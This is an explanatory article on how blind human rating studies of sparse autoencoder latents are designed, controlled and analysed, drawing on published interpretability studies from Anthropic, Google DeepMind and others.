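# Blind human rating of sparse autoencoder latents: how the studies are designed, scored and analysed

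## What is being rated, and why the raters are kept blind

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a neural network's internal activity into pieces called latents, and blind human rating tests whether people can understand them. The SAE is itself a small network, which researchers train on the activity of the network they want to understand, usually a language model. A rater looks at one latent at a time, usually through a page of texts that activate it, and judges whether it has a meaning that a person could state. The rater does not know which method produced the latent.

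### From an activity vector to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called its activity vector, which later layers use in their computations. In some layers, each number belongs to one neuron, a unit of the model. The list may contain thousands of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

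An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper with which the AI company Anthropic brought the technique wide attention, write it this way:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity vector at one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and $i$ indexes the latents (many papers call them "features"). Each latent has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is the same for every text, and an activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is zero or positive and measures how strongly the latent responds to that token. For example, at the token "U.S." in "410 U.S. 113", a latent for legal citations might have an activation of 6, a latent for abbreviations 2, and all the others 0. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as the constant plus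 six times the first direction plus twice the second.

In the 2023 design, the SAE computes each activation by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Training reduces both the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and its reconstruction and a penalty on the activations. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse by driving most activations to zero. In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), raters at Google DeepMind judged latents from SAEs that had about 131,000 latents each, of which roughly 20 to 150 were active on an average token.

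### What the rater sees

In an invented example, a rater opens the display for a latent that fires on legal citations. The page has perhaps twenty short passages, with darker shading on tokens with higher activations. The shading is dark on "U.S." and "113" in "Roe v. Wade, 410 U.S. 113", and dark again in "under 42 U.S.C. § 1983". A line from a tennis report, "Nadal v. Federer", has faint shading on the "v." The page also lists output effects, the next tokens that the latent makes more or less likely, with "F.2d" and "Cir." near the top. The display omits the name of the method that produced the latent.

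The rater writes an explanation, such as "citations of court cases and statutes", and judges how well the page supports it. Anthropic's 2023 study used a points rubric for this, while Google DeepMind's raters chose between "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". Raters may disagree about an example that doesn't fit, such as a weak activation on the "v." in a line about tennis. One may dismiss it as stray because it is weak, while another may widen the explanation to "a 'v.' between two names", which no longer covers the statute on the page.

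Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to requiring a written explanation. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell texts that activate it from texts that do not, even if the person can't put that meaning into a sentence. Most studies still require a written explanation, which is useful because a second person can check it.

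### The trouble with neurons

Neurons can have displays too, but these are often hard to interpret. In Anthropic's small test model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. A rater can list these but cannot name one idea that connects them. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its activation alone does not show which of the four a new text contains, and turning it down to change how the model handles Korean will also disturb how it handles dialogue.

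The superposition hypothesis is a leading explanation of why single neurons respond to more than one concept. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which works as long as few concepts are present at once. Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation showing that training can favour shared neurons even when the network doesn't need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts each have a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Because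 training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that fires for two contexts.

This is why researchers expected SAEs to do better. With more latents than neurons, two concepts need not share a unit, and the sparsity penalty favours describing each token with a few fitting latents over many ill-fitting ones. In one successful example from Anthropic, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples, and it had just one. They say they picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, so it doesn't show what the thousands of others are like.

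### Why researchers ask people

The Arabic latent was easy to analyse because a computer can identify Arabic characters by their character codes. Bricken and colleagues point out that most latents can't be checked this way, and give text about fantasy games as an example. Comparing whole SAEs requires a measure that works for any latent.

Training an SAE produces two measures automatically, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but neither measures whether the latents are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show how far these measures can mislead. They trained four SAE designs on artificial activity vectors built from 3,200 known directions, using the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some directions occur far more often than others, all four designs explained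 about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true directions while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

Before turning to a rater, Anthropic's team looked for a better metric. Among other things, they tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but this did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. In 2023 they concluded that "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment".

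Researchers have since introduced many other measures, but these have not replaced that judgment. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings those two got worse as training went on, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. A third score in the suite imitates human rating. One language model writes an explanation of a latent, and a second uses it to predict where the latent fires. This score was stable from run to run, but Chanin could not use artificial data with known answers to test whether it tracks quality, because the directions in that data have no meaning that words could describe.

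So researchers check the automated rater against people. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a language model as a rater only so far as its verdicts correlate strongly with human ones. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, also compares its automated judge with people. Three annotators repeated the judge's task on 30 latents, and the judge matched them on 97.3% of predictions, although the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. Human ratings serve as the reference because nobody has found a better one, but no one has validated them against the true contents of a language model either.

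### What blinding guards against

Raters who know which SAE a latent came from can favour one method without being dishonest. For example, a researcher who has spent months on a new kind of SAE might rate 100 of its latents alongside 100 from the old kind. Most displays are easy to rate, but on the doubtful ones she looks a little longer for a pattern when the latent is hers and gives up sooner when it isn't. If five of her latents are rated interpretable as a result, and five of the old ones are rated uninterpretable, the new method leads by ten percentage points when there is no real difference.

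The effort a rater puts in can change the rating. Bricken and colleagues mention latents that made no sense to them at first but that they understood on closer inspection. The differences between designs are also small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared their new "gated" design with the usual one in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and estimated a difference of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2. With 342 ratings in 171 pairs, rating the new design one step too high about 22 times would produce that difference even if there were no real one.

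A rating is blind when the rater does not know which of the methods under comparison, or arms, a latent comes from. The rater sees displays from all the arms in mixed order and in the same format. A blinded rater may still be generous or tired, but she cannot favour her own method unless something in the display reveals the arm. This matters most when the rater has a stake in the result, as raters often do. In Anthropic's 2023 study, the blinded rater was Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, who had written the scoring rubric with a colleague.

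A study is single-blind if only the raters are kept from knowing which method produced each latent, and double-blind if the people who prepare the displays or analyse the scores don't know either. Both groups can bias a result without rating anything. Someone who prepares displays can regenerate a page that looks broken, and may be quicker to notice a fault when the page comes from the method they favour. An analyst has to decide whether "Maybe" counts as half a "Yes" and which incomplete ratings to drop, and those choices are less open to bias while the arms are still labelled A and B.

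The label "double-blind" does not specify who was blinded. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their study double-blind in the introduction to their gated SAE paper, but their method section describes only raters who did not know the source of the latents. One co-author implemented the study, another designed and analysed it, and a third had developed the new SAE design. This split probably helps, since the analyst was not judging his own invention, but it is not the same as analysing the scores without knowing which arm they belong to.

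Researchers also call a study "blind" when they hide other things from the raters, so readers should check what was hidden. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated explanations of 40 latents without seeing an automated system's scores or each other's labels. This protects against copying, but not against favouring one method over another. Paulo and Belrose did their own rating without seeing how strongly the latent responded in each example.

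### What blinding cannot do

Blinding makes raters treat the arms alike, but it does not ensure that their explanations are correct. Suppose the legal latent responds to anything in the house style of one publisher of court reports, including its index pages, and every passage shown to the raters happens to contain a citation. A blind rater will write "legal citations" and give a high score. A rater who knew the source would do the same, and both would make the same mistake with a similar latent from the rival method. The explanation would be wrong, though the comparison between the methods might still be valid.

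In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such errors. They picked out the latents that best separated the classes in a range of labelled datasets, and some of the automatically written explanations for these latents were incorrect. Korznikov and colleagues tested how good explanations look when part of the SAE is random. They kept each dictionary direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting point and had language models write and test the explanations. The average score was 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same design. That angle is fairly generous, so these SAEs could still learn a good deal. A harsher variant, which fixed at random the pattern that each latent responds to, did worse, but around 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. The judges were language models, but a blind human rater would see the same sort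 of page and face the same temptation to find a theme in it.

Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out whether an explanation is true of it. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activity vector, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Ratings cannot replace such experiments, but they can cover a random sample of latents from each method. Most of a study's design goes into making those samples and their scores comparable across methods.

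### The order of decisions

Each choice in a rating study limits the ones after it, so the order matters.

1. The organisers choose the arms and decide which controls (items whose expected score helps to interpret the rest) to mix in with them.
2. They assign latents to raters and hide the source. If each rater sees only one arm, no later analysis can separate a strict rater from a poor method.
3. They choose which of a latent's activations to show, from the strongest alone to the whole range.
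4. They lay out the display: how much text surrounds each highlighted token, and whether output effects appear.
5. They fix the question and the scale, and a way for raters to record doubt.
6. They settle how to turn the ratings into a comparison. This comes last in the work but belongs on paper before the first rating arrives, because an analyst who has seen the scores by arm is no longer blind.

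## Choosing what to compare and which controls to mix in

The share of latents that raters call interpretable depends on the raters as well as the SAE. It varies with how long they look at each page, how many exceptions they allow, and how readily they find a theme in twenty passages of text. If two teams both report 70%, one may have had a better SAE and stricter raters.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compared neurons from ordinary language models with neurons from a redesigned kind. Three annotators followed the same written rule, but two called about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the third about 20%. With only one annotator's figure, a reader could not tell whether it reflected the neurons or the annotator.

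The annotators agreed more about the comparison. All three called about 60% of the redesigned neurons interpretable, so they all ranked the two kinds in the same order. They still disagreed about the size of the gap, which was 40 points for the strict annotator and 20 for the others, because the strict annotator was stricter on only one arm. Rating two arms together therefore protects the direction of a result more than its size. Raters also need to see both arms in the same session, or at least in one mixed batch. They learn what to look for as they go, so last year's figure for neurons is a poor baseline for this month's latents.

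### The usual comparisons

The model's own neurons are the obvious comparison, since they already exist and respond to the same texts. If raters find latents more readable than neurons, as they clearly did for Bricken and colleagues, then training the dictionary was useful. But many other ways of splitting up a layer's activity might also beat neurons. The percentages of readable latents and readable neurons also have different denominators. Anthropic's main dictionary had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, so 10% of the latents would be about 410 readable units, while 60% of the neurons would be about 307.

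Some parts of a model have no neurons to compare latents with. An MLP layer passes each of its numbers through a non-linear function, which gives each number a separate role. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such function. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate all its directions and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing what the model does, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual numbers to be meaningful.

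Comparing a new SAE design with an older one can show whether the new design loses readability in exchange for better reconstruction. The comparison is only fair if the SAEs are about equally sparse. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared their JumpReLU design, which sets an activation to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, with two others. For each design, layer and location in the model, they picked the SAEs whose average number of active latents was closest to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from each of the 81 SAEs. The three designs received similar ratings, but this doesn't show whether all three are good.

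An arm can also use another kind of dictionary, such as a transcoder. A transcoder learns to produce a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation vector. Raters can judge latents from both by the texts that activate them. A tie would mean that people can interpret the triggers of both equally well, but it would not show which dictionary describes the model's computation better.

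A random sample of a dictionary's latents shows what a typical latent is like, provided the organisers say what they sampled from. Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 latents that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, which left 3,636 of the 4,096. If one arm has many more dead latents than the other, excluding dead latents from both makes that arm look better than it is.

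A random sample can also miss important latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents firing on more than 10% of tokens tend to be harder to interpret, and that these made up fewer than 0.06% of any dictionary. Their human study had 135 latents per design, so a random sample would usually contain none of them, even though they come up constantly when someone reads the model's activity token by token. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire would include them.

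Other studies pick latents for a purpose. Crowdworkers have rated latents that belong to a circuit, a set of units that together produce one behaviour, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated labelled classes. Ratings of such latents are relevant to the people who will use them, but they don't describe the dictionary as a whole. To measure the effect of the selection, organisers can mix in random latents from the same dictionary. Comparing selected latents from two dictionaries favours the larger one, because the selection procedure has more candidates to choose from.

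### The softmax linear unit ratings

The 2022 study deserves a closer look, because Anthropic ran it the year before its SAE paper and later drew lessons from it. The team hoped to make neurons readable by changing the model itself. In an ordinary model, each neuron's input passes through a fixed function on its own. Elhage and colleagues replaced that function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), in which the neurons of a layer compete:

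$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each input by its share turns 4, 1, 4, 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2, 0, which almost removes the weak signals. A concept spread evenly over four neurons, as 1, 1, 1, 1, shrinks to a quarter of its size in each, while a concept on one neuron, as 4, 0, 0, 0, stays almost unchanged. Training should therefore favour neurons that each carry one concept.

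On its own, the change made SoLU models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team then added layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, after the SoLU. After that, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, so a difference in readability ratings could no longer come from one model simply being weaker.

The raters, who were some of the paper's own authors, judged neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one, blind and in random order. The page for each neuron typically showed 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the neuron's strong firings in shades of red. The rater spent one to two minutes on the page and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest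 firings.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the rate was about 35% for ordinary neurons and about 60% for SoLU neurons. The gap was similar at all four of these sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the rates were 33% and 42%, or about 20 and 25 of the 60 neurons in each arm. The standard error of a gap like this is about nine points, so the result is compatible with no benefit. The team suggested that large models have subtler neurons, which raters can't work out in two minutes.

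The study also had a third arm. A SoLU model differs from an ordinary one in both its activation function and its extra normalisation, so the team trained a 16-layer model with only the extra normalisation and rated 60 of its neurons, bringing the total to 660. Its score was about halfway between those of the other two models, only around 12 points from each, and 60 neurons are too few to place it precisely. Still, the result suggests that the new activation function may not account for all of the improvement.

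The main weakness was that the pages showed raters only strong firings, which SoLU is designed to make clean. The strict annotator from the start of this section had been less willing to ignore weak firings. One of the team later sorted about a thousand examples, without blinding, for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that after normalisation many weak firings had nothing to do with either word. The normalisation seemed to be bringing back the mixed signals that SoLU had suppressed. Anthropic has since said in a note added to the paper that it has become more pessimistic about the measure, which it thinks is probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons have one meaning each. A comparison can be blind, matched and randomised and still mislead if the pages leave out the range of firing strengths in which one arm is worse.

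### Random models and random dictionaries

A negative control is something that ought to score badly, so it gives the study a floor. Neurons and older SAEs can't be relied on for this because they may score well. Some automated tests have a built-in floor. Bricken and colleagues asked a language model to use a latent's explanation to guess which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Half of the candidates were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Latents averaged 74% and neurons 58%. When people judge whether something is interpretable, the organisers don't know what guessing would score until they include items with no meaning.

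Researchers can build a control by randomising either the model or the SAE's dictionary. Anthropic's team randomised the model to test whether their latents reflected what it had learned or only regularities in the text. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of code or LaTeX, and the team could not interpret them.

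They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. But they inspected these latents outside the blind study, knowing what they were, and people who expect nonsense may stop looking sooner. They published the displays and invited readers to check, which helps but doesn't replace rating these latents blind alongside the others.

At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a JumpReLU SAE with random starting weights as a control on one layer of a trained model. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote the explanations and made the predictions. The random SAE scored markedly worse than the trained ones, but its average score was still clearly above zero, perhaps partly because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations.

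The five human raters never saw the random SAE, which was used only in the automated scoring, so their tie between the three designs is hard to interpret. The designs may be equally good, or the raters' three-way question may be too coarse to detect a difference. Including an SAE that everyone expects to fail would have helped, because if the raters had marked it down, readers could trust them to notice a bad one.

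Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a stronger reason to include such an arm. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model. The first was the trained model. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input). The third had its embeddings redrawn at random too. The fourth was the model before training. The fifth was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, which should leave nothing to interpret.

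They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, write an explanation for each. The same model then saw passages with tokens marked, and judged from the explanation whether the latent had fired on those tokens. The score is the chance that the model ranks a true marking above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the model with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. Among the latents from layers 0 and 4 that the paper prints in full, the four from the noise version scored between 0.46 and 0.57, and the four from the trained model scored between 0.84 and 0.99. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower and the gap between them and the trained model was wider, which fits Anthropic's finding in its one-layer model.

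The random models probably do well because their latents are simple. One fires on "papers", another on "trainers", another on "tasks", so it is easy to predict where each will fire. In later layers, the trained model's latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the random models' latents did not. The random models may have such latents because text already has the sparse structure that an SAE is trained to find. If an activity vector is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of mostly zeros, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but not the sparse list, so an SAE can still find it. Heap and colleagues show this only in toy examples and don't claim to have settled the cause.

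Human raters might separate the two better than Llama did. One latent from layer 28 of the trained model fires on the company name Procter & Gamble. The automated explanation was about fragments of words, and the latent scored 0.71, but a person would see the company's name at once. On the other hand, a rater asked whether a latent has one clear meaning should answer yes for one that fires on the word "papers".

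So a human study without a random model can't show how much of its 70% comes from what the model learned. Adding neurons as a comparison doesn't fix this, because an SAE trained on a random model might also score higher than the trained model's neurons. The problem is smaller when comparing two SAE designs on the same model, though single-token latents can still hide a difference because both designs get easy marks on them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Organisers could do the same and report the single-token latents separately.

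| What is random | What stays real | Where it has appeared | What a high rating would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Text and dictionary training | Open inspection by Bricken and colleagues; automated scoring by Heap and colleagues | Raters reward patterns already in the text |
| Dictionary | Trained model | Automated scoring by Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Even arbitrary directions look meaningful |
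| Input embeddings | Trained weights and dictionary training | Automated scoring by Heap and colleagues | The scoring finds themes in noise |
| Passages on the page | Layout and shading | Can be built for any study | Raters find themes in noise |

### Control items a study can build

Training an SAE on a random model takes about as much compute as training any other arm, while making pages of unrelated text takes almost none. To make these pages, the organisers copy the activation values from a real latent's display onto tokens in passages unrelated to each other, so that the shading looks normal.

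Drawing the tokens at random makes the control weaker, because most tokens in English are common words. In Heap's noise version, the automated explainer described several latents as prepositions, articles and conjunctions, and a human rater might do the same and count it as a theme. A better method is to take one passage, with its highlighted token, from each of twenty different latents. Every token then looks like something a latent might respond to, but nothing connects them. The control pages also need output effects, because raters will soon recognise a control if only those pages lack them.

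One control tests whether raters notice when a latent has two meanings. The organisers make a page by combining ten passages from a latent for DNA sequences with ten from a latent for Arabic script. Under the 80% rule, the right answer is "not interpretable", because each meaning fits only half the passages. A rater who accepts the page as "unusual characters" is being too generous.

Including latents with a known meaning shows whether raters make the opposite error, rejecting something real. Bricken and colleagues offer four candidates, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They correlated each latent's activation with a computer test for its category and got 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The base64 correlation is low mostly because the test also accepts hexadecimal strings, which activate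 a different latent. These four are easy to recognise, so rating them correctly shows only that a rater is paying attention. A study of subtler latents also needs subtler positive controls, with meanings that someone has confirmed by hand. It is best to avoid well-known published examples, because an experienced rater may remember which kind of unit they came from.

Repeated items measure how consistent the ratings are. The same page can be shown to the same rater an hour later, when she has probably forgotten it. If she changes her answer on a fifth of the repeats, small differences between the arms mean little. Showing her new passages from the same latent tests whether her verdict depended on the passages she saw. Having several raters score the same items would also help with disagreements like the one over the ordinary neurons. Elhage's team traced that disagreement to one annotator's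 stricter standard by talking to each other after they had unblinded the data. If all three had rated the same neurons, the difference would have been visible in their ratings.

Raters can know that some pages contain no pattern. Telling them makes it easier to say that a page has none, in every arm of the study. They should not know how many such pages there are, or they will start counting the ones they have found.

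### What 20 control pages do to a headline rate

Suppose a study mixes 20 pages of unrelated text among 200 latents. Raters call 140 of the latents (70%) interpretable, but also 5 of the 20 control pages. They seem to find a theme in about a quarter of pages that have none.

Subtracting 25 points from 70 would be wrong, because raters can make this mistake only on latents that have no theme. Let $N$ be the number of latents that do have one. If raters accept all of these, and a quarter of the rest, then

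$$N + 0.25\,(200 - N) = 140,$$

which gives $N = 120$. About 20 of the 140 were false, and the corrected rate is 60%.

Twenty control pages give only a rough estimate. With 5 of the 20 accepted, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 9% to 49%, which puts the corrected rate between 67% and 41%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 70%. With 15 of 60 accepted, the interval would be about 15% to 38%, and the corrected rate would be between 65% and 52%. At one to two minutes a page, the extra 40 pages take a rater about an hour.

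The sum also assumes that raters never reject a real theme. Suppose the latents with known meanings show that they miss one in ten. The equation becomes $0.9N + 0.25(200 - N) = 140$, and $N$ rises to about 138, or 69%. The two errors nearly cancel, and the headline rate turns out to be right by luck. In general, if $r$ is the observed rate, $f$ the rate at which raters accept pages with no theme and $s$ the rate at which they accept real ones, the corrected rate is

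$$\frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

Raters may also be more likely to see a single theme in real latents that lack one than in random text, because many of these latents have two or three partial themes. In that case the formula overestimates the true rate.

A comparison between arms is less sensitive to this. If raters in the same session call 40% of the neurons interpretable, the first correction turns that into 20%, and the gap between latents and neurons grows from 30 points to 40. As long as raters are equally easy to fool in both arms, their mistakes shrink the gap but can't reverse it. They may not be equally easy to fool if the two kinds of display look different. A neuron that fires weakly on almost everything and a latent that fires rarely produce different patterns of shading, and one pattern may suggest a theme more readily than the other. The organisers can check by building half the control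 pages with activation values from neurons and half with values from latents, then comparing how often raters accept each kind.

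## Assigning latents to raters and hiding their source

In two Google DeepMind studies, each rater judged between 24 and 81 latents, most of them from dictionaries of more than 100,000. The organisers must choose which few latents each rater sees. They also need every rater to judge all the arms under the same conditions, without being able to tell which arm a latent came from.

### Drawing up each rater's list

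The organisers first decide which latents count as live, using the same threshold and text for every arm. A latent that fires once in five million tokens will probably look dead in a sample of one million tokens and live in a sample of 100 million. Measuring one arm on the smaller sample would therefore drop rare latents from that arm alone.

The share of live latents can differ a lot between arms. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs and SAEs of the usual design on Gemma-7B, an open Google language model with seven billion weights. On the MLP output of layer 27, between 0.6% and 1.7% of latents were live in the usual SAEs and between 3.5% and 6.1% in the gated ones. They write only that they sampled latents at random for their raters. At that layer, more than nine in ten latents drawn from the whole dictionary would have given raters a blank page, so they presumably drew from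 the live latents. On the residual stream at layer 6, the live share never passed 39% in the usual SAEs but was above 80% in most of the gated ones. Ratings of live latents then cover a minority of one dictionary and most of the other, and readers can't tell unless the organisers also publish the live shares.

A script draws latents at random from the live ones in each arm. The draw has to be final before anyone looks at the latents' pages, because swapping a dull page for a better one would mean choosing the sample by hand. Some pages will fail to load, so the organisers need a replacement rule, such as taking the next latent on the random list.

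The arms' latents must also come from the same places in the model. An SAE can read activity at any layer and at several sites within it, including the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. Latents are easier to interpret in some of these places than in others. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) judged 30 random live latents at each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. They called 97% of them interpretable at layer 2 and 60% at layer 8. A study that drew the new design's latents from layer 2 and the old design's from layer 8 could find a large difference even if the designs were identical. To prevent this, the organisers draw the same number of latents from every arm at each combination of layer and site.

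Every rater should get latents from every arm in every cell. A script then shuffles the pages across cells and arms, in a different order for each rater. Without the shuffle, one arm might get most of its ratings while the raters were still learning the task or after they had tired.

The last step is to remove anything that identifies the source. The SAE's name in the heading is the obvious example, but file names, links, browser tabs and the latent's number in its dictionary can also reveal the source. Most of the usual SAEs that the DeepMind team trained had 196,608 latents, and most of the gated ones had 131,072. At those sizes, a third of a usual SAE's latents have numbers too high for a gated one, so a rater could tell where latent 150,000 came from. The organisers should give each page a random code instead. Someone who isn't rating should keep the key that links codes to latents until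 the last rating is in, because raters who find out the sources as they go will learn to recognise each SAE's latents.

### Two designs from Google DeepMind

The 2024 gated SAE study covered two models. For Pythia-2.8B, it used SAEs on all three sites at layers 4, 12, 16, 20 and 28, which makes 15 combinations of site and layer. Each of five raters judged one gated latent and one standard latent from every combination, or 30 pages per person.

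For Gemma-7B the layers were 6, 13, 20 and 27, which makes 12 cells. Six of the seven raters judged one latent from each SAE, or 24 pages, and the seventh judged two from each, or 48. Each SAE therefore received eight ratings.

In the JumpReLU study of the same year, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, a later Google model. The study had 81 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three layers (9, 20 and 31), the three sites and three levels of sparsity.

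| Study and model | Raters | Arms | Cells | Ratings per SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, Pythia-2.8B | 5 | 2 | 5 layers × 3 sites = 15 | 5 | 5 × 2 × 15 = 150 |
| Gated, Gemma-7B | 7 | 2 | 4 layers × 3 sites = 12 | 8 | 8 × 2 × 12 = 192 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 3 | 3 layers × 3 sites × 3 sparsity levels = 27 | 5 | 5 × 3 × 27 = 405 |

In both studies, each rater saw every design equally often in every cell, so an analyst can compare one rater's scores for different designs within a cell.

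The JumpReLU study matches SAEs more closely because it treats sparsity as part of the cell. The gated study's team trained several SAEs of each design in each cell, with different numbers of active latents, and they don't state which one supplied the latent for the raters. They did match the designs by training computation, giving the usual SAEs 50% more latents because a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation per training step.

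Because every rating uses a new latent, the 150 Pythia ratings cover 150 latents from 30 SAEs, and one unusual SAE can't determine the result. But each SAE gets only five ratings. If raters accept three of the five latents, the 95% interval for the SAE's true acceptance rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The design is therefore suitable for comparing kinds of SAE but not for ranking individual SAEs.

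It also produces no repeated ratings. If one rater accepts her gated latent from layer 12 and another rejects his, we cannot tell from the data whether the latents differ or the raters do. The team found weak signs that their raters judged differently, but they could not check whether two people would agree about the same page.

A small overlap in the latents assigned to raters would have allowed a rough measure of their agreement. In nine of the 81 JumpReLU combinations of cell and design, three for each design, all five raters could have judged the same latent instead of five different ones. Any two raters would then have had nine latents in common, and the study would still have had 405 ratings, covering 369 latents.

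### Two narrower designs

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, drew 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They shuffled the 100 latents and kept the source of each hidden until they had rated them all. They judged 41 transcoder latents interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. For the SAE, the counts were 38, 8 and 4.

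The transcoder is ahead by three latents, or six percentage points, and the standard error of that gap is about eight points, so the result is consistent with a tie or a modest advantage for either side. Fifty ratings per dictionary describe these two dictionaries far better than five would. But a single layer can't show whether the result would hold elsewhere in the model, and the DeepMind studies found enough variation between layers to make that a concern.

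Kissane and colleagues rated 30 latents from each of 14 SAEs (12 for GPT-2 Small, one for Gemma-2B and one for a two-layer model), 420 in all. The study had no comparison arm, so there was no source to hide. Its average of 80% for GPT-2 Small depends on the team's own standard, applied to its own SAEs. They warn that the samples are small and that human judgment may be flawed.

Such a figure is more trustworthy when more people rate the same latents, provided that they work separately. Two researchers who rate together and agree on one answer may catch each other's oversights, but they produce one rating instead of two, and nobody can measure afterwards how often they disagreed.

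### How raters can still recognise the source

Raters can sometimes work out where an unlabelled page came from by the way the work is given to them. In the gated study, a debugging problem led the team to have the Gemma attention SAEs rated separately, so the raters knew the site of those latents. This affected 64 of the 192 Gemma ratings (four layers, two designs and eight ratings per SAE).

The damage was probably limited. The raters knew they were looking at attention latents but not which design had produced each one, so the comparison between designs was still blind within that batch. Comparisons between sites are more vulnerable to bias, because raters may expect attention latents to be harder and may have been more or less generous on the day they rated that batch.

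Neurons are probably the easiest arm to recognise, because they fire much more densely than latents. In a JumpReLU SAE with 131,072 latents and about 70 active per token, the average latent fires on about one token in 1,900, while many neurons have some activity on most tokens. If the display shades every activation, a neuron's passages are lightly shaded nearly everywhere, while a latent's have one or two dark tokens on a white background. After a dozen pages of each, a rater who knows the field will easily tell them apart. Any study that compares latents with neurons has this problem, including the one by Bricken and colleagues.

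Organisers can remove the firing frequency and the histogram of activations from the page with little downside. They could also shade only activations above about a tenth of the unit's maximum, which makes the two kinds of page look more alike. But weak activations are also evidence about what a unit means. The softmax linear unit study, for example, found that its readable neurons had messy weak firings. Hiding weak activations helps keep raters blind, but it makes the test easier for the arm whose weak firings are messier. It is usually better to show them and measure how well raters can guess the source.

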